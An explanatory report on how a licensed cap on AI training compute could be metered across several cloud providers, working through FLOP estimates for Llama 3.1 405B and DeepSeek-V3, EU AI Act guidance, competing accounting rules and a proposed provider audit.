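# Metering compute against a licensed cap across several cloud providers

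## What a compute cap would count, and who would keep the count

Developers train an AI model by running a program that works through a large body of data and gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A training run is one such process from start to finish, and compute is the arithmetic it requires. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so governments and researchers have come to see compute as something a regulator could limit.

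A compute cap, in the strict sense, is the total amount of compute that a licence allows its holder to use. If the holder rents machines from several companies, each company sees only its own part of the work, so someone has to measure what each supplies, convert it to a common unit and subtract it from a single balance. No government appears to have issued such a licence as of December 2026.

### Chips, hours and operations

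AI models are trained on AI chips, which are processors built to do very many multiplications at once. The familiar kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and a large training run needs thousands of them wired together. A data centre of that size costs a great deal before it earns anything, so many developers rent chips from compute providers, which may be large cloud companies or smaller data-centre operators. These providers sell time on their chips, which can be measured in accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one AI chip allocated to a customer for one hour, whether the chip is busy or idle.

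The work a chip does is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) rather than accelerator-hours. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of these steps. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed, and accelerator-hours are how long somebody has hired it.

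Converting accelerator-hours into FLOP requires a figure for utilisation, the share of their peak rate that the chips achieve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses Nvidia's H100 as its reference chip, with a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, supply 2,688 accelerator-hours in a week. At their peak rate they would perform about 10^22 FLOP. If they average 40 percent of the peak, counting every operation they perform, the total is 3.8 × 10^21, but the hire charge is the same. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, several hundred times the most that those sixteen chips could perform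 in the week.

### Thresholds, ceilings and caps

Three different rules get called compute limits, and only one of them needs a running balance.

A threshold triggers duties when a training run passes it. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) summarises the Act as requiring any general-purpose model trained with more than that to undergo safety evaluations and red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Training one model above the threshold doesn't change how much compute the developer may use for the next. A ban can work the same way, even when it is called a cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft on which Andrea Miotti worked, uses "cap" for a ban on developing AI systems above a threshold. On its face, such a ban leaves a developer free to train any number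 of models just below the threshold.

A capacity ceiling limits how much computing power someone may hold at one time, measured in chips or in FLOP/s. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster outside monitored facilities. Such a ceiling limits total computation only by making it take longer. Sixteen H100s at their peak rate would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's limit for a single run, and the ceiling is intended to make a large illegal run on unmonitored chips impractically slow. An inspector can check compliance by counting hardware, without records of how it was used. US export rules also rate chips by capacity.

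Under a drawn-down cap, the licence grants a quantity of compute, and each use reduces what is left. The next job may start only if enough remains after everything the holder has already used at every provider, so the cap requires a running balance.

A threshold and a drawn-down cap differ less than these definitions suggest. Suppose a regulator forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP. If it only checks the developer's estimate beforehand and the logs afterwards, nobody has to keep a balance. But if it wants to stop a run at the limit, somebody has to count the compute as it is used, so each run needs its own account. This is fairly easy in one data centre, but doing it across four providers raises the same problem as metering a licensed cap.

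Some recent proposals limit how a company divides its compute rather than how much it uses in total. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested minimum shares for customers and for published safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an example in which these are 70 and 25 percent, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. The amount of compute in that 5 percent could still grow, because the company's total may keep growing.

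### From licence to balance

A licence might allow a developer to use up to 10^25 FLOP on one training run. The developer would give the licence number to every provider it rents from, so that all the use counts against one cap. Each provider would meter the chips it allocates to the run. Someone would convert the readings into FLOP by a common rule, and the provider would report the result, under the licence number, to a shared registry that records the cap, the reported use and the remaining balance. The registry would subtract each new amount from the balance, a step known as drawdown. When the balance runs out, a provider would have to refuse the next job or halt the current one, unless the developer obtained a larger allowance.

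For example, a developer with a cap of 10^25 FLOP might have used 3 million H100-hours from provider A and 2 million from provider B. At 40 percent of peak, one H100-hour yields 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP, so the developer has used 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP from A and 2.8 × 10^24 from B, and 2.9 × 10^24 remains. If it now asks provider C for 2.5 million hours, or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, filling the request would break the cap. Each provider's share is less than half of the licensed total, and C could not discover the problem from its own records.

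The proposals closest to this arrangement differ on who should keep the count. The technical *Appendixes* to Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human give the job to the state. The custodian of the hardware would report to a US agency the total computation performed, and the agency would also keep a database of all runs estimated above 10^25 FLOP. Later, custodians would report to an international agency as well. In the essay's main text, *How to not build AGI* adds metered training, in which a "governor" licenses a set amount of work, after which the user needs new permission.

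*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting compute on the chip itself. A central authority gives each chip a finite budget of FLOP, and once that is used up, the chip stops or slows sharply until its operator gets a new licence. The cap is drawn down as the chip is used, and this would work even in a data centre with no internet connection. But each budget covers only one chip, and a training run uses thousands. The paper acknowledges that a developer could split a large run into smaller tasks that each stay under the limit. Among other remedies, it suggests central licence servers, which would again require a registry.

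Other proposals borrow from carbon markets. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a total compute cap for all high-stakes training runs in a given period, divided into permits that developers can trade. The permits would be risk-weighted, so a registry would have to deduct fewer of them for the same FLOP when the developer had stronger safeguards. Christoph is optimistic about metering because cloud providers already track use to the GPU-hour. But a GPU-hour is a unit of time, and an invoice for a million of them shows neither how many operations the chips performed nor which model they were training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) offers a mathematical model of incentives, in which rational companies use fewer FLOP under tradable allowances than without them, but a regulator would still need a way to measure the compute used.

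### Where the count can fail

Such an account has four weak points: measurement, attribution to a run, completeness across providers, and timing.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main body of data, and omit earlier tests and later refinement. The EU's figure is cumulative and includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The count also depends on number format, since an operation on shorter numbers is less work. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The rules in *Keep the Future Human* add to a model's total the training of any larger model that produced its data, but leave out discarded trial models. Leaving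 them out may be sensible for judging how capable a model is, but it is awkward for a cap, because the trials ran on the same rented chips and a registry that relied on providers' meters would have to subtract their compute.

A cloud provider can see that a customer's chips were running, but it is much harder to tell what for. A customer may use the same cluster to train a new model and to answer the users of an old one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that answering users, known as inference, takes little compute per request but can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude over the life of a popular system. If a registry counted all of a developer's hours against the developer's training licence, serving customers would use up the licence. Counting only the hours labelled as training would avoid this, but the registry would have to trust the developer's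 labels.

If a provider does not report usage, or the regulator does not know the provider exists, more of the cap will appear to remain than actually does. Developers can also split work so that no single job triggers a rule that the whole would trigger. This is called compute structuring, and newer training methods that tolerate scattered hardware make it easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) addresses missing records from the data centre's side, with what it calls compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, a verifier checks the register, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run.

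That argument covers only the chips the verifier knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A national licensing scheme with a few cooperative cloud companies could tolerate that gap more easily than a treaty between rivals could.

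These proposals give too little attention to timing. Keep the Future Human proposes starting with quarterly good-faith estimates of compute. Ten thousand H100s at 40 percent of peak perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so a run that started with the quarter could exhaust a cap of that size two months before the quarter's report was due. Faster reporting would help, but two providers that check the registry in the same minute could still each find enough balance for a job and start one, together exceeding the cap. The usual solution is reservation and settlement, in which the registry sets aside part of the balance before the work begins and later replaces it with the measured amount.

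### What the law contains, and what the proposals add

Legislation has used compute figures as thresholds. The EU's threshold is in force. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and on operators of very large clusters, until President Trump revoked it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the rules of three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a stronger measure before the US Congress, the Ban Superintelligence Act. Under the bill, a new Department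 of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for "advanced" AI and could move the threshold as the technology changed. Such a permit would authorize a type of work without setting a total amount of compute that the holder could use.

Proposals for international agreements are more specific about numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them. Four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open. The other four set limits above which training would be forbidden, and those limits differ by a factor of a thousand. One of these four is *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, which the campaign group ControlAI promotes.

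| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Oversight of training from | Limits on capacity | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Inspectors approve each run |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | Renewable licence for each chip |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 | Licences for developers and providers |
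| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Oversight above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 | Licences in tiers |

Only the last two provide for licensing developers. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) describes how this might work in the United States. Developers would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP and would have to submit a risk management plan. Cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly a hundred H100s at peak, would need their own licence and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model. Licensing the providers is a useful step towards a shared cap because it gives the regulator authority over the companies that would run the meters. But the training licence gives developers no compute allowance to use up.

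The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires permission for each run above 10^22 FLOP. Anyone planning such a run must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing. The estimate is part of the application, and the draft sets up no account to charge compute against as the run proceeds. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the same treaty and keeps the limit per run.

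Koopmanschap and Barten class the 10^25 line in Keep the Future Human as a licensing threshold, which slightly overstates its role. In the essay, that figure triggers registration and reporting, while the licence tiers depend on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. The essay still contains most of the parts of a cap that is drawn down as compute is used: a hard total, hardware that can require new permission after a set amount of work, custodians who report what their machines have done, and an agency with a database. It does not explain how the agency should add up a single run spread over several custodians' machines.

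## Measuring one training run: Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3

Before a registry can add up compute from several providers, somebody has to be able to measure a single run at one of them. They can start from the model and calculate how much arithmetic its training needed, or start from the chips and the hours they ran. In 2024, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about the largest Llama 3.1 model and DeepSeek-V3, respectively, for outsiders to try both methods. Newer models have long overtaken these two, so the runs are useful mainly as worked examples.

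### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. This costs about twice as much, because each layer needs one calculation to pass the error back to the layer before it and another to find the change in its own parameters. Together the two passes cost 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

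training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25.

The formula omits part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a passage, and the omitted part grows with the length of the passage. Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, but it used roughly 800 billion tokens, or 5 percent of the total, to extend the model to passages of 128,000. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report a more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25. The short formula gives a figure about 6 percent lower. They consider this difference small, and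 for a threshold it usually is. Under a cap of 4 × 10^25, however, the choice of calculation would determine whether the run was legal.

DeepSeek-V3 needs more care because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. N is therefore 37 billion, and with 14.8 trillion tokens the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula. That would raise the total to 3.7 × 10^24.

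### Counting from the hours

The second method multiplies the number of chips by the hours they worked, their peak rate and their utilisation. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives about 30.8 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. A provider that counted usage against the licence at the peak rate would record 2.9 times the compute the model required. The implied utilisation, counting only the model's necessary operations, is 35 percent.

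Meta reports 38 to 43 percent on the same basis. The figures probably differ because Meta measured speed only while the job was training, but the chips were also assigned to the job at other times. At 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the speed Meta reports for 16,384 chips with passages of ordinary length, the run would have taken about 26 million chip-hours. Interruptions, restarts and other stages of training probably account for most of the remaining 4.5 million.

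The two methods are not fully independent, because both rely on the model's parameter count. Meta's percentages are model FLOP utilisation, which engineers calculate by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP each token requires and dividing by the chips' peak rate. If a developer understated its parameters, its reported utilisation would fall in proportion and the two estimates would still agree. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, so that a large gap prompts an investigation. Across 23 models for which the information existed, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The comparison is a good way to find mistakes, but the provider would need its own measurement to catch a developer who used the same false parameter count in both estimates.

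DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with export rules. It also reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that rate by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly 2.664 million, which suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total from the training speed instead of reading it from a meter. A total calculated that way would leave out any time the chips spent waiting. DeepSeek says that training was stable and that it never had to return to an earlier version, so the omission may be small, but a registry would still want the meter reading.

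### Two peak rates for one chip

Halving the length of the numbers from 16 bits to 8 typically doubles a chip's peak rate. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers, so its utilisation depends on which peak is used. Zhao and colleagues report that each chip ran at 432 trillion FLOP/s, or 43.73 percent of the 16-bit peak, which implies a peak of about 988 trillion. At that peak, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the 2.664 million chip-hours, and the operations the model required are 35 percent of that total. At the 8-bit peak, the chips could have performed 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and utilisation falls to 17 percent.

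Neither peak describes the whole run, because DeepSeek performed most of the large matrix multiplications in 8 bits but kept attention, the output layer and several other parts at higher precision. Since a single run can mix formats this way, a provider that knows only the chip model and the hours cannot tell which peak applies.

| Method | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 pre-training |
|---|---|---|
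| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Hours at 40% of the 16-bit peak | 4.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Hours at the 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Hours at the 8-bit peak | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

DeepSeek's run could therefore count against a licence as anything from 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a sixfold range. DeepSeek also spent 124,000 hours on training with longer passages and on post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Including those hours brings the 16-bit peak figure to 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, while the 8-bit figure is about twice the threshold.

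Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally, whatever its numerical format, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in either precision. If a provider cannot separate the formats running on one chip, they would have the provider assume the shortest format and use that format's peak throughput, which errs toward overcounting.

### What developers have disclosed since

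Developers that release their models' weights often still publish the inputs to the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses them to estimate 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. It estimates 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters active, which was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Each run used less than one-twentieth as much compute as Meta's.

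Much less is public about closed models. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that, among the companies with specialised reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about training methods or the division of compute. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the parameter counts of closed models from how much factual knowledge they contain. But the formula needs the active parameters and the token count, and even an accurate estimate of a model's total size provides neither. A licence could require developers to disclose both numbers to a regulator, but the cloud provider would still have no obvious way to check them.

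### Work that the formula leaves out

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recalculate them when needed. If a developer recalculates everything, each token requires a second forward pass, and the chips perform 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6, which is 1.33 times the amount the formula gives. Running half of the forward pass a third time would raise the ratio to 1.5.

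Utilisation also depends on whether recomputation is counted. A chip that reaches 40 percent of its peak on necessary operations reaches 53 percent if a full recomputation is included. A counter on the chip would include the recomputation, while a calculation from the model would leave it out. The two example runs avoid most of this problem because Meta did its main pre-training without recomputation and DeepSeek repeated only a few operations that take little compute. Even so, Zhao and colleagues give two utilisation figures for DeepSeek-V3, 43.73 and 38.94 percent. The first counts all comparisons between tokens in attention, while the second leaves out the half that would compare a token with later text the model has yet to predict.

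Sparsity raises a similar question about which operations count. Some chips can skip half of the parameters when those parameters are zero and follow a pattern of small blocks. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on nonzero parameters. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would also count every multiplication by zero that the hardware carries out. The second rule is easier to apply in a meter because the first requires someone to inspect the developer's software.

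More radical designs replace most multiplications with simpler steps. Erben and colleagues suggest that for one of them, BitNet, the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16. However, they get that number from the energy the operations consume, and an operation that uses less energy still counts as one operation. A registry that adopted the smaller coefficient would be subtracting energy savings from a balance denominated in FLOP.

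Large runs also fail often. In one 54-day period, Meta's job stopped 466 times, 419 unexpectedly, and faulty hardware caused most of the unexpected stops. After a crash, the chips restart from a saved copy of the model and repeat the steps since that copy. The repeated steps use compute but add no new tokens to D. Meta says useful training still took more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. Sixteen thousand chips running for 54 days amount to about 21 million chip-hours, so up to 2.1 million of these may not have gone to useful training. Counted at the 16-bit peak, that lost time would come to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice DeepSeek-V3's total necessary work.

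Reserved chips can also stand idle for longer periods. Meta trained on up to 16,000 chips in a cluster of 24,000. It owned the cluster and could use the rest for other work, but a customer who had rented the whole cluster for the run would have paid for 50% more chips than the job needed. If the registry counts accelerator-hours, it has to decide whether to count all reserved chips against the cap or only those assigned to a job.

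### Charging a fixed rate per hour

Counting a fixed number of FLOP for each hour on each type of chip, as in the earlier example of a 10^25 FLOP licence, avoids most of these difficulties. The rate in that example, 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, overstates Meta's necessary work by 16 percent and DeepSeek's by 15 percent, which is close enough for many purposes. The two errors are similar partly by luck, because DeepSeek's mostly 8-bit run achieved about the same share of the 16-bit peak as Meta's 16-bit run.

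A fixed rate avoids disputes about the parameter count, the number format, recomputation and the developer's utilisation figures. Two providers with the same chips would count the same compute against the cap for the same hours, and neither would need to see the customer's model. It is still uncertain how much training the customer gets from those hours.

Developers would respond to the rate. A developer who raised utilisation from 35 to 50 percent would get 43 percent more necessary work for the same deduction. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could bring a larger gain, up to double the work. Developers already want both improvements because they save money, but under a cap the improvements would also let them train a larger model within the licence. The rate would have to differ by chip, and if the regulator set it too low for one chip, demand would shift to that chip.

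A fixed rate would discourage some waste, since customers would return idle chips sooner and avoid unnecessary recomputation. But work that keeps chips waiting for memory could use up a licence quickly while the chips performed relatively few operations. Zhao and colleagues explain that generating text one token at a time is this kind of work. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, requires a lot of generated text.

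Counting chip time at the peak rate for the fastest available format gives the regulator a firmer guarantee, since the chips cannot perform more operations than are counted. The regulator could offset the overcount by setting a larger cap. But if it allowed for Meta's 35 percent utilization and a later developer reached 60 percent, that developer could do 1.7 times the expected work. A cap on actual FLOP would need better measurement, so it may be more accurate to describe what providers can enforce as a cap on chip-hours, expressed in FLOP for convenience.

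### The European Commission's method

EU law already requires developers to estimate training compute, so that the regulator knows which models have passed 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer may use either a hardware-based or an architecture-based method. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent, and the developer must keep a record of how it was made. Once a model meets the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office.

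The count covers compute that contributes directly to changes in the model's parameters. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text or other training material produced by a model). Generating synthetic data is arguably an indirect contribution, because it changes no parameters until a model is trained on the data. However, recital 111 of the AI Act includes it among the activities that improve a model before release.

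Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 to simplify the EU AI Act and reduce its overlap with other rules. It also announces new guidance on general-purpose AI, so a developer preparing an estimate now should check the 2025 method against that guidance.

A tolerance of 30 percent is reasonable for a threshold that sorts models into broad classes, but generous for a running balance against a cap. On a cap of 10^25 FLOP, it amounts to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost enough to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. A developer that could choose a method at each of four providers would also have reason to pick the lower estimate every time, so the errors would accumulate instead of cancelling out.

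Erben and colleagues would remove that choice by averaging the two estimates. They recommend the geometric mean in the main text of their study and the harmonic mean in its annex. When one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the two averages differ by less than 2 percent, so the inconsistency matters little. A more serious weakness is that the average always falls between the two estimates, even when the true figure does not. If both estimates omit the same failed runs, for example, the average will omit them too.

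### Which compute belongs to a model

Even a perfect meter would not determine which work counts against the licence. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for deciding this. The first is to count everything the developer spends on developing a model, including work that the finished model did not strictly need. The second exempts free, openly available resources that already exist, and the third exempts activities that only reduce risks to society. The remaining four are to permit reasonable estimates, require itemised reports, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly.

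Erben and colleagues draw a narrower boundary. They count a computation if it changes the final model's parameters or produces training input that depends on the model's current state. Both papers were written with thresholds in mind, but their disagreements matter just as much for a cap.

| Activity | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the final model | Count | Count |
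| Generating reusable synthetic data | Count | Leave out |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Count, unless the teacher was free and open | Leave out, but count running it |
| Abandoned versions and failed experiments | Count | Leave out |
| Training that only reduces risks | Leave out, with a justification | Count |

Fine-tuning used to take so little compute that it could be ignored. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of it on Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 percent of pre-training. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU hours. But post-training made up about 20 percent of the compute for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Erben and colleagues also propose that developers need not track minor activities that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, which would exempt a share of compute almost as large as R1's post-training.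 Under a cap, this exemption would let developers regularly leave some of their compute uncounted, and they would have a good reason to move work into the exempt activities.

The simple formula also fails for reinforcement learning, because most of the compute may go into producing examples. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to train on it. An estimate based on the training step alone would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. Llama 3's fine-tuning data is a milder case. Meta generated between 10 and 30 answers to each question and kept the best. Generation takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training takes 6, so, for answers of similar length, producing the candidates took between three and ten times as much compute as one pass of training on the chosen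 answer. The answers came from recent versions of Llama itself but could also have been used to train another model, so it is hard to say how to classify them under Erben and colleagues' distinction.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, extends the boundary of a training run further. DeepSeek used outputs from an R1 model to improve V3's reasoning. Casper and colleagues object that V3's published cost of less than $6 million left out the training of this teacher. They are right that the figure is narrow, and DeepSeek itself acknowledged that it excluded earlier research and experiments. But charging the full compute of both V3 and the version of R1 that DeepSeek later released would count V3's pre-training twice, because that version started from V3's base model. Meta's models overlap too, since Meta used the 405B model to improve its smaller ones.

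A regulator applying a threshold may want to count the same compute toward every model that benefited from it. Under a cap, the registry should deduct each operation once, when it happens. If the teacher and the student train under one licence, the registry can simply add their hours. If they have separate licences, or the teacher predates the licensing system, the registry needs a rule for where to count the teacher's compute, and a developer would prefer to train the teacher under whichever licence has the most compute left.

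It is easier to count experiments against the cap than to attribute them to a particular training run. Meta tested its plans on small models using up to 10^22 FLOP each, and a hundred of the largest would have added less than 3 percent to the main run. DeepSeek's tests of 8-bit training used more compute relative to its main run. It trained a model about the size of V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. With 21 billion active parameters each, the two models would have needed about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 8 percent of V3's pre-training. Erben and colleagues leave such work out because its lessons advance the field in general. Casper and colleagues count it because developers could otherwise relabel parts of a project as research. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also leaves out discarded versions and recomputation,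 which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole. Metering at the provider favours Casper and colleagues' rule, as it did for the discarded trials discussed earlier.

Under a licence, a developer could exploit the exemption for open resources by releasing a half-trained model, downloading it again and continuing without the earlier compute being counted. Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. If a developer started from another company's open model, only the additional training would count. EU guidance takes a related approach to responsibility. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies a model may take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.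 For DeepSeek-V3, counting pre-training alone, a third would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could do a lot of fine-tuning below that threshold, and a cap would have to count it from the first operation.

Exempting safety work is harder to justify in a metered system. Casper and colleagues want to avoid penalising developers for teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, but they would require an auditable explanation of why the work did not also improve the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues reject exemptions based on purpose because the same training often improves both safety and capabilities. It would be simpler to grant a separate allowance for safety work in advance. The provider could then count every hour in the usual way, and the regulator would not have to decide after each job whether to restore the hours used.

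The proposal for separate cost and compute limits could help where a developer buys answers from another company's model and cannot know how many FLOP they took. Cost is a weaker check on DeepSeek's own run, since the company calculated it by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed price of $2 each. A registry would have to time regular updates carefully. If it doubled the compute counted for each H100-hour during a run, a developer with half its cap left could use only a quarter of the hours it had planned for the whole run, so each licence should keep its original conversion rate.

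## Auditing the compute that cloud providers sell

The calculations so far for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 rely on figures that their developers chose to publish. A regulator could get a second source of data from the cloud provider, which has to know how many chips each customer rents, and for how long, to bill them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme modeled on banking, where institutions must establish who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. A compute provider would convert the chip-hours it billed into FLOP and check the identity of any customer approaching a set amount.

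In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for providers, who would protect developers' models from theft, keep records of use, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. Two of the technical tasks matter for a cap. Compute accounting here means estimating each customer's use, and workload classification means determining whether the compute went to training, inference or something else. Heim and colleagues judged both feasible for large jobs, mostly with data that providers already collect.

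*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) develops the accounting half into a reporting procedure for export controls, called a compute provisioning audit. The United States might, for example, sell chips to a foreign cloud company only if the company supplied no more than a certain amount of FLOP to non-US customers, and the audit would show whether it had stayed within that limit. No such condition exists yet. As of July 2026, US export rules did not regulate cloud access directly, though a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the rules, do so. The audit is therefore only a proposal, but it needs most of the measurements that a licensed cap would need.

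### The audit step by step

The provider begins by gathering the logs of the chips it allocated to each customer and the bills it sent for them. If it has readings of utilisation or power draw, it adds those. It then calculates the compute from the chips and their hours, as in the Llama 3.1 example:

FLOP = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer reserves 10,000 H100s for 30 days. The provider bills 7.2 million chip-hours, but its readings show that the chips were working for only 80 percent of that time. While working, they averaged 45 percent of their 16-bit peak, counting every operation. The formula gives 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

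The provider has to measure utilisation over the same seconds that it counts as active. Utilisation averaged over the whole month, including idle time, is 36 percent. If the provider multiplies that figure by the active seconds, it subtracts the idle time twice and gets 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth too low. Avellar and Grunewald don't specify which period to average over, so a regulator that wanted comparable figures from several providers would have to specify one.

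A provider without utilisation readings may instead use the billed hours and a default utilisation. With a default of 40 percent, the same month comes to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, 11 percent more than the measured figure. The provider may also estimate compute from power consumption, but Heim and colleagues point out that a chip's power draw is not proportional to its work, so the provider would need to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip. These fallbacks make the audit practical but, like the European Commission's two methods, they let the provider choose whichever figure suits it.

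Next, the provider adds up the hours used by all the customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours it billed, since the bill doesn't list FLOP. In the example, the jobs account for 5.76 million of the 7.2 million hours billed. During the other 1.44 million hours, the chips were either idle or running something that the job records omit. At the same utilisation, they could have performed another 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The check is a good way to find missing jobs, as long as somebody asks for evidence that the idle chips were idle. It can't reveal chips that the provider lent to a customer without charging for them.

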